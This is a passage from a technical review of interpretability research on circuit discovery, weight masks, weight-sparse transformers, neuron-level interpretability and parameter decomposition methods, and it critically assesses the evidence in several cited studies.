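where E is the set of all edges and σ(lₑ) is the probability of keeping edge e. The new search therefore avoids the edges in R where it can. On the Mary and John task, they found these two subnetworks:

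| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On the other benchmarks they tried, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every subnetwork was at least 91% accurate.

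Without the penalty, the masks found by two searches from different random starting points overlap by 18.5% on the Mary and John task and by 20% to 26% on the six grammar tasks. Yu and colleagues had measured edge overlaps of 15% to 21% between different grammar tasks in the same model. The comparison is rough because their masks also covered weights. Still, it suggests that low overlap between the masks for two tasks is poor evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms, since two masks for the same task may overlap only slightly more.

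A and B differ more in their connections than in their nodes. Each uses about 70% of the graph's nodes, and their node overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for nodes chosen at random. Since edge masks keep all the weights inside each node, A and B are better described as two ways of connecting mostly the same heads and MLP layers than as two modules in different places.

### Twenty subnetworks and a chain of three edges

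Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. The subnetworks averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. That conclusion seems to underrate the 11 shared edges, which reach over 90% accuracy on their own. Twenty random subnetworks of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common.

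Within the 11, they found a chain of three edges that is 86.7% accurate by itself. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. They also removed these edges from the otherwise complete model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

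The model still works after any one of these edges is cut, but it fails after any two are cut. Cutting one edge already breaks the chain, so the intact model must have other ways to compute the answer. It is unclear why a second cut does so much more damage.

These results help explain the complement accuracies of about 46%. Chen and colleagues treat A and B as complete because the rest of the network does no better than guessing between two names. But the network without A still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, and B alone gets every answer right. All 20 subnetworks contain the three-edge chain, and removing the chain alone makes the full model fail. So a subnetwork that includes the chain will probably pass the complement test whatever its other edges do. The search also trains the complement to fail. A score near 50% shows that the subnetwork includes something the rest of the model depends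 on, but not that it includes everything the model uses for the task.

The chain probably works differently from the intact model, by counting names. Its attention head normally suppresses the token the model is about to predict, so in the full model it works against the correct answer. In the chain, only the head's values receive any input, so it should attend equally to every position and suppress each name according to how often it appears. John appears twice and Mary once, so "Mary" would get the higher score.

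Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model can do the task without the chain. Average accuracy fell to 52.3% when they removed it from the subnetworks they had found, and no subnetwork exceeded 80% when they prohibited all three edges during the search. But when they separated the prompts by whether the right answer was the first or second name mentioned, they found sparse subnetworks that worked well without the chain. They take this as evidence that no component is indispensable.

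However, separating the prompts makes the task much easier. If the answer is always the first name, a subnetwork can copy that name without identifying which name is repeated. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of prompts also matters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, but a circuit found on either task alone was not. On the mixed prompts, which require tracking the repeated name, the three edges together seem nearly indispensable, at least for this search and with zeros as replacements.

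### Several mechanisms or several descriptions of one?

Wang and colleagues had already found redundancy in the Mary and John task. Backup heads contribute little until a researcher removes the main heads, and then take over their role. Chen and colleagues say their finding is different because their subnetworks are all active when the model runs normally. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because they test each subnetwork with about 96% of the edges set to zero, a far larger removal than the ones that activate backup heads. A better test would measure how much B's edges contribute to the answer in the intact model.

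The search may also have created part of B's ability, as searches on random networks do. Penalising the edges an earlier search selected pushes the new search towards edges the model may not normally use for the task.

Results with Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, suggest that the training objective strongly affects how much the masks from different runs overlap. When Chen and colleagues trained the masks only to give the right answer, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6.4%. When they trained the masks to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. The toy network illustrates a possible reason, since either path alone gives the right answer but outputs x instead of 2x. Training a mask to match the full network's output therefore favors keeping both paths.

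The circuit found also depends on the search method. ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads within a layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two methods of scoring components and found that their circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

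*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead attributes this kind of variation to the search picking among many versions of one computation. The researchers studied how five Pythia models copy a token from an earlier repetition of a sequence, and repeatedly extracted circuits from inputs with common or rare tokens. The circuits differed, but the edges shared by most groups of inputs recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. Activations were also interchangeable between the groups. The researchers recommend keeping only the edges that most runs select.

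They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

The 11 edges in Chen and colleagues' subnetworks seem to fit this interpretation better than the one the paper gives. Low overlap shows that a list of edges is not unique, but two different lists can still describe the same mechanism.

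### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that a task should have several subnetworks:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output scores, whichever other edges are on. A subnetwork's effect on the scores is then a sum over its edges.
2. Round this effect to a grid with spacing δ. If there are D scores across all the prompts and each edge changes a score by at most B, subnetworks with s edges can produce at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ different results.
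3. If there are more subnetworks than results, two of them must have the same rounded result, so their effects differ by at most δ.
4. If there are enough more, some group with the same result is too large for all its members to overlap heavily. Two of them must therefore have few edges in common.
5. If a subnetwork's scores differ from the full model's by less than half the margin between the model's top two answers, it gives the same answers as the full model.

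The assumptions are stronger than Chen and colleagues suggest. The first step leaves out normalisation and treats the network as linear near its normal state, even though the subnetworks omit about 96% of the edges. The counting steps show only that two subnetworks agree with each other, so their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption.

The theorem may not apply to real tasks either, so the experiments are better evidence. The proof works only if there are more subnetworks than possible results. It uses one switch per attention head or MLP layer, so GPT-2 small has 156 switches and at most 2¹⁵⁶ subnetworks. Even with one score per prompt and only ten possible values for each score, the possible results would outnumber the subnetworks after about 47 prompts. Similar prompts probably produce similar scores, which would reduce the number of results, but the proof doesn't use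 this.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can try every subnetwork. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test whether only one explanation satisfies the chosen criteria, in which case the explanation is called identifiable. Each connection in their networks is a single weight, so enumerating circuits is much like trying every weight mask.

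Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has only 18 weights, not counting biases, but they found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly in isolation. They then counted the ways to label the units in each circuit as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average.

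As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number, up to about four gates. A network with more to do may have less spare capacity, which would explain the reduction. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

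These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. The circuits also only had to be sufficient, so the network might not need any of them. Choosing the smallest circuit would reduce the count, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network. The problem remains for a researcher who wants to know how the network computes its answer.

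### Repeating the search with weight masks

Csordás and colleagues checked whether their weight masks were repeatable. They trained ten small image networks on CIFAR-10 and chose ten random pairs of classes for each network. For each pair they trained two separate masks, which overlapped by 93.3% on average.

This is much higher than the 18.5% for edge masks on the Mary and John task, but the networks and tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Csordás and colleagues also used networks trained without dropout, and they note that dropout would encourage redundant sets of weights. Finding the same mask repeatedly doesn't show that it is the only one that works. If one path in the toy network were slightly stronger than the other, every search might select it, and the masks would be identical even though the other path also worked. The double-addition experiment by Csordás and colleagues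 suggested that the hidden layers contained several subnetworks able to add.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, compared the subnetworks that pruning keeps with others of the same size. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and pruned it in two ways, removing either the smallest weights or the least important heads and MLP layers. They stopped before performance fell below 90% of the full model's. They also made random subnetworks, and "bad" ones from the parts that pruning had removed, with random additions where needed to match the size. They then reset each subnetwork to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again.

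With heads and MLP layers, the random subnetworks mostly did as well as the selected ones. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as older language models that don't use transformers. The choice mattered more with single weights, where the random subnetworks did worse than the selected ones and the bad ones averaged only 0.51.

The surviving heads also varied between runs. Across five random starting points, agreement on which heads survived ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so pruning could remove any of them with about equal success.

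*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) found that weights chosen for one task can also work for others. It compared masks chosen for each of ten tasks with masks chosen for BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words. At the same density, the word-prediction masks scored at most 2.2 points lower than each task's own mask, and on some tasks they scored higher.

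Both BERT studies fine-tuned the remaining weights after pruning, so they show which subnetworks can learn a task, not which ones already perform it. Most of Prasanna and colleagues' subnetworks also kept over half the model, so any two of those would overlap substantially.

Researchers seem to have tested the uniqueness of weight masks in language models less thoroughly than that of edge masks. Chen and colleagues masked only edges, partly to keep the theory manageable, but their overlap penalty would work unchanged for weights. Because there are many more weights than edges to switch on or off, a search over weights would probably find many alternatives. The search itself might have created some of them, so researchers would also need a comparison with a randomly initialised model.

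## Training networks with few weights, then masking their units

Weight masks and unit masks differ so much in ordinary networks because each unit has many weights. An MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights and 768 outgoing ones, and a mask that keeps the neuron also keeps every weight between it and the other units that stay on. A researcher can avoid this by training a new network in which each unit has only a few weights.

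In the earlier example of a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), no unit mask could keep the diagonal and remove the other two weights. If training had already set those two weights to zero, keeping all the units would keep only the diagonal. Weight masks and unit masks could still differ, because a unit mask can't remove a nonzero weight between two units that it keeps, but they could differ on far fewer weights.

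### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks of this kind at OpenAI. The networks resemble GPT-2 but learned only Python code, and most had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, set all but the largest weights to zero, ignoring signs. Every matrix keeps the same share of its weights.
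3. Reduce that share slightly for the next step. It falls from 100% at the start to its final value about halfway through training.

In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training. A weight at zero still receives updates and can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough, so the set of connections can keep changing during training.

A weight's size alone is poor evidence that the network needs it, as *Skeletonization* found in the 1980s. This matters less here because training continues after each removal, so the network can shift its computation onto the remaining weights. Gao and colleagues also tried the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues, which gave a slightly higher loss at every density.

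The networks limit activations as well as weights. At several points in each layer, only the largest quarter of the activations pass through. The networks also include one dense table that scores the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits how many MLP neurons can be active and leaves the weights dense.

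### Masking the units

Gao and colleagues then froze the weights and searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They put masks in four places:

- on the residual channels that each attention or MLP layer reads, just after normalisation
- on the channels that each layer writes, just before they join the residual stream
- on the MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity
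- on the queries, keys and values of the attention heads.

Each unit has a score τ between −1 and 1. Its gate is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise, with no random sampling. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, much like the straight-through gradients described earlier. The loss includes the usual penalty for each unit kept. Training produces one mask for all prompts and token positions. Masked units take their mean activation over the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues decided against using activations from matched prompts because the two prompts share information, such as the variable name in one of the tasks.

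The researchers helped the search in several ways. After training each mask, they adjusted the number of units until the circuit just reached a target loss, usually 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescaled the final scores and tuned the search settings for each network and task over 256 runs. They trained the masks to produce the right answers rather than match the full network's outputs, which makes it easier for a mask to create a function instead of locating an existing one.

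A circuit's size was the number of nonzero weights between the units kept after masking. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense one. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from measuring circuits by their number of weights. If ten units in a circuit read from ten others, a dense network has 100 weights between them, but a sparse network might have only 15 with the same number of units. Fewer weights do make a circuit easier to trace by hand, but we can't tell from the weight count whether the task involves fewer units.

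### How one network closes a string

A string in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 weights, and works in four steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
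3. The last token has a positive query that hardly varies, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the value from there.
4. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Together, the two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 weights connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could find such a circuit by following the weights, without starting from a task. That looks harder for their other examples. The main channels of a circuit for closing nested lists have 283 connecting weights, and parts that they left out of their description add another 1,217.

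The nested-list circuit provides the best evidence that these explanations apply to the whole network. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unmasked network did fail on long nested lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. The researchers had simplified this circuit by hand, removing redundant parts and rescaling two signals to compensate, but the prediction concerned inputs the mask search had never used.

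### The cost, and a bridge to dense networks

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit this pattern. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it, and they don't expect sparse networks to match the most capable models.

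Sparsity also directly reduces the network's ability. At a fixed width, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The researchers could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this limit and the amount of computing required as open problems.

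To study an existing dense network, researchers trained a sparse network alongside it and connected the two with "bridges." Before every attention and MLP layer, one map converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and another converts them back. Training includes runs that start in one network and switch to the other partway through, and the output of these runs should match the dense network's predictions.

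They tested the bridges by changing one unit in a four-layer sparse network and carrying the change over to a four-layer dense one. When they altered the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense network evidently has an activation direction that controls which closing quotation mark it uses. But it could compute and use that direction through quite different connections, so these tests don't yet establish that the sparse circuit explains the dense network.

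### Are the circuits faithful to the sparse network?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer networks trained on short stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of the Mary and John task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Drori measured circuits by their number of units, which avoids the counting problem above. On the first two tasks, all three sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. On the third, only two did, and the difference was smaller. The networks were not closely matched, ranging from 0.5 to 1.4 million nonzero weights, but the advantage of sparse training does seem to hold when circuits are measured in units.

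The circuits did not always describe what the network was doing, though. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No network would have learned this rule from stories, yet a mask that kept about 30 units got over 95% of the answers right. The search could therefore create a function as well as find one, although this took more units than the roughly 10 needed for the real pronoun task.

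Some of the masked networks also worked differently from the originals. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the value channels the mask kept respond almost only to names. Another unit was positive on male names in the full network and negative on female names in the masked one.

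The clearest failure came from the simplified Mary and John task, with prompts such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. In the prompts used to train the masks, the two names always had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked just as well. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it was following something closer to the right rule. Drori trained 100 masks from different starting points, and 77 reached the target loss, but many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

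Normalisation explains some of this, because it amplifies the few signals that a mask leaves on. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full network, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one network but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the only cause. The width of sparse networks may also contribute. One of Drori's sparse networks has 3,072 residual channels, compared with 128 in the dense network, so a unit mask has many more switches to fit to the task.

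Drori set masked units to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their mean activations. Gao and colleagues used means, so Drori's results don't carry over directly to their circuits. Drori suspects that using means would be more faithful but would add about 100 units to the circuit for the pronoun task. In a comment on the post, another researcher proposed a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which discarded units to switch off, so that a circuit can't depend on a favorable combination of deletions.

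### What single weights do

Switching off one weight at a time, while leaving everything else on, also avoids convenient combinations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of nonzero MLP weights in four networks. For each weight, they found the places in ordinary text where switching it off changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters.

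They then tested the rule on new text. They removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this undid. They repeated the measurement with the weight restored only where the rule did not apply. If the first restoration undoes 80% of the damage and the second undoes 20%, the rule scores 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

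| Network | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

A single weight is therefore much more meaningful in a sparse network than in a dense one. Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse networks have no reliable short description. About a quarter of the weights that affect predictions most do have one, which is a higher share than among nonzero weights overall.

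### Pruning a vision transformer

Training a sparse network takes a lot of compute, so pruning an existing network would be a convenient alternative if it had the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then trained the remaining ones further to recover accuracy. The main pruning method multiplies each weight's size by its typical input and removes the weights with the smallest results. Because further training also changes a network, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training for comparison.

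Zhang measured the weights and the circuits separately. For the weights, an algorithm divided the units of each MLP layer into groups so that little connection strength crossed between groups. The modularity gap is the amount that crosses when the weights are shuffled minus the amount that crosses in the real network, so a larger gap means more modular weights.

To find the circuits, Zhang trained unit masks much as Gao and colleagues did, with one mask for each of 100 image classes, but trained them to match each network's own decisions and prevented normalisation from amplifying the remaining signals. Before comparing circuit sizes, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they were equally faithful to their own networks.

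| Network | Modularity gap | Units in a circuit | Surviving weights in a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but the circuits had slightly more units. Further training without pruning left the modularity gap at 0.27 and enlarged the circuits less than pruning did.

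The pruned circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original ones. We would expect nearly the same reduction from pruning alone, since it had left the networks with 3.3 and 10 times fewer weights. The circuits' share of their networks' weights rose slightly after pruning.

The two measures differ because a layer's weights can divide into neater groups without any class depending on fewer units. Most of the added modularity came from the pattern of removed weights. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% pruning was 0.33 rather than 0.54. The pruning method ranked weights without regard to class, so it did not favour separate circuits for separate classes.

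The circuits could have been the wrong thing to measure, so Zhang tested whether they contain what each class depends on. Zhang pruned the network to 70% without further training, then restored the removed weights that lay between units in a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes, measured by the probabilities the network gave them. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or between random units, undid at most 42%. Pruning reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in their circuit returned it to 92%. This is unusually direct evidence that a unit mask can locate important weights, although removing the circuit from an otherwise intact network would be a different test.

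### Sparse during training or afterwards

Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse weights, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. This is plausible but untested, and the two approaches differ less than it implies, because Gao and colleagues' networks also start out dense and Zhang's are trained further after pruning.

The amount of sparsity may matter as much as its timing. A unit with 768 incoming weights still has about 77 after 90% pruning, whereas the four main components of the string-closing circuit are connected by only 41 weights in total. Even after 90% pruning, units have too many weights for a unit mask to select just a few.

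Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, provide some evidence that sparsity can come late if the network has time to adapt. They took trained language models and made their attention sparse while leaving the weights dense. Each attention head has a gate for every pair of token positions, and the gate from position j to position i is open with probability

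σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ is the query and kⱼ the key. A closed gate stops all information passing between those positions in that head. Unlike the masks of Gao and colleagues, the gates vary with the input, and the network's weights train along with them. Training minimises the number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a fixed target, slightly above the original model's.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, with a loss of about 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B, a much larger model, used 0.44%. Draye and colleagues then counted the heads needed to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Copying a string of letters took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in heads is better evidence than the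 reduction in links, because a model that has lost over 99% of its links would have fewer of them in its circuits anyway.

These circuits describe the sparse model better than the original. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50% on the "Mary and John" and "greater-than" tasks. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the training to reorganise the computation. But the low overlap means a researcher can't use the sparse model's circuit as a simplified account of the original.

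Another option is to create new units in a trained network while leaving its function roughly unchanged. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced every attention and MLP weight matrix in GPT-2 small with the product of two sparse matrices. The new units lie between the two matrices, and each reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. After brief further training, the converted network had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse network they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used about 21 million tokens and the sparse training 2.9 billion, though the first figure leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

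Circuits in the two networks were about equally small on two tasks. On the Mary and John task and the Python documentation task, removing the converted network's circuits did harm, while removing the sparse-trained network's circuits did little or none. This is only a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because the sparse-trained network kept about 32% of its weights, many times the share kept in theirs, and had no limit on its activations.

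## Components that are neither single weights nor single neurons

Weight masks and most activation masks rely on the assumption that each part of a network corresponds to a particular set of individual weights or units. Training with sparse weights makes this more likely, but it may not hold in an ordinary network.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). W is the sum of two simpler matrices, A and B. A has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so it sends twice the sum of the inputs to each output. B has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it sends the first input minus the second to the first output, and the negative of that difference to the second output. On the input (1, 1), A outputs (4, 4) and B outputs (0, 0). On (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (2, −2).

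To keep A and remove B, we must make the layer output zero on (1, −1), so the two weights in each row must be equal. Since they are 3 and 1, a mask can make them equal only by deleting both, which also removes A. Masking units with zeros can't help, because it is a restricted form of masking weights. But if we rotated the inputs and outputs by 45 degrees, the same layer would have weights of 4 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a mask could remove B and keep A by deleting the 2.

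### Are neurons natural parts?

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, but those of the MLP neurons are not, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (1.41, 0), apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Since rotating the activations changes the result, training may align functions with individual neurons. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

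*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits built from different components of Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the channels that the same layers write to. With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, where a neuron is counted separately at each token position. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long learned list. The tests replaced only MLP neurons and left the attention layers running, so they don't measure the size of the whole mechanism.

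Until recently, most researchers thought neurons were poor units for understanding networks. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread this kind of evidence. It treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", so a neuron with one job on each side would count as two clean poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures also depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

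Cammarata attributes many of the remaining mixtures to neurons that, during training, start detecting patterns related to those they already detect. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had combined unrelated things.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a small selection of its MLP neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the selected activations increased the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though some had several unrelated ones.

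The sparsity result may not apply to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still far above 7.8%. The number needed rose about twentyfold, so a complete account of a larger model's computation would need to include many more parts, even if each part were easy to describe.

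*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. It finds that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The texts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but it makes the same contribution each time.

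This is good evidence that many neurons have describable roles, but a mask also needs parts that belong to one task, and a neuron can have a clear meaning without doing so. If a researcher trains a mask for the Gospel fact and it keeps the "John" neuron, removing that neuron could also damage the fact about the password cracker. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts.

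Some functions don't correspond to units, as in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues. An intermediate option is to treat small groups of neurons as the components. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) does this by approximating a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables, one listing sparse combinations of neurons and the other giving the strength of each combination at each token.

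Individual weights could still be misleading even if each neuron had one clear function. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that parts of a transformer pass signals through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two parts can therefore have a large effective weight between them that is useless or even harmful. These interference weights make it harder to infer a mechanism from the connections a mask keeps.

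### Splitting the weights differently

Parameter decomposition also looks for functions in the weights, but it learns how to divide the weights through training. Its components, like A and B in the example, are whole patterns of weights that add up to the original network's weights.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. Together, the weights involved still form one direction in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. Removing that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

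The components of a good decomposition must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and few directions within a layer. Braun and colleagues call the first requirement faithfulness, which here means matching the network's weights rather than its behaviour.

APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that stores its features in superposition. But each component had as many parameters as the whole network, the researcher had to choose k in advance, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

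*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses these problems with a method called SPD. It builds components from parameter subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix and so takes up much less memory. A small trained network predicts which subcomponents matter, so SPD needs neither k nor the gradient estimates. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones where APD struggled.

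The latest version, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as

   W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

   where each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount of u. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate functions in superposition.
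2. Run the original network on some text. A second network, also a transformer, reads the hidden activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position.
3. Give each subcomponent the mask value

   m = g + (1 − g)r

   where r is between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on. One with g = 0 can have any value from 0 to 1.
4. Run the network with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions.
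5. Do this with random values of r, and again with values chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.
6. Train the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce both divergences. Add penalties for high importance, for subcomponents that matter on many inputs, and for a large Δ.

Training determines whether each part is on or off in the masks described so far. VPD training instead determines how far each part may be turned down, and this limit can change from one token to the next even though the masks apply to weights.

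The earlier matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), illustrates the effect of the penalty on importance. A and B each have rank one, so they could be the matrix's subcomponents. On (1, 1), only A is important, because B outputs nothing and the layer outputs (4, 4) whatever B's mask value is. Splitting the matrix into its two rows would also give rank-one pieces, but both would be important on (1, 1) and on (1, −1). If most inputs are like these, the penalty should push training toward A and B.

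If most inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the best split would be into columns, because each of those inputs would need only one column. A decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and a different set of texts could give a different list of mechanisms for the same network.

### Removing parts in any combination

Suppose two parts of a network add 5 and −5 to the same output on some input. Scaling them by m₁ and m₂ changes the output as follows:

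| m₁ | m₂ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +5 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

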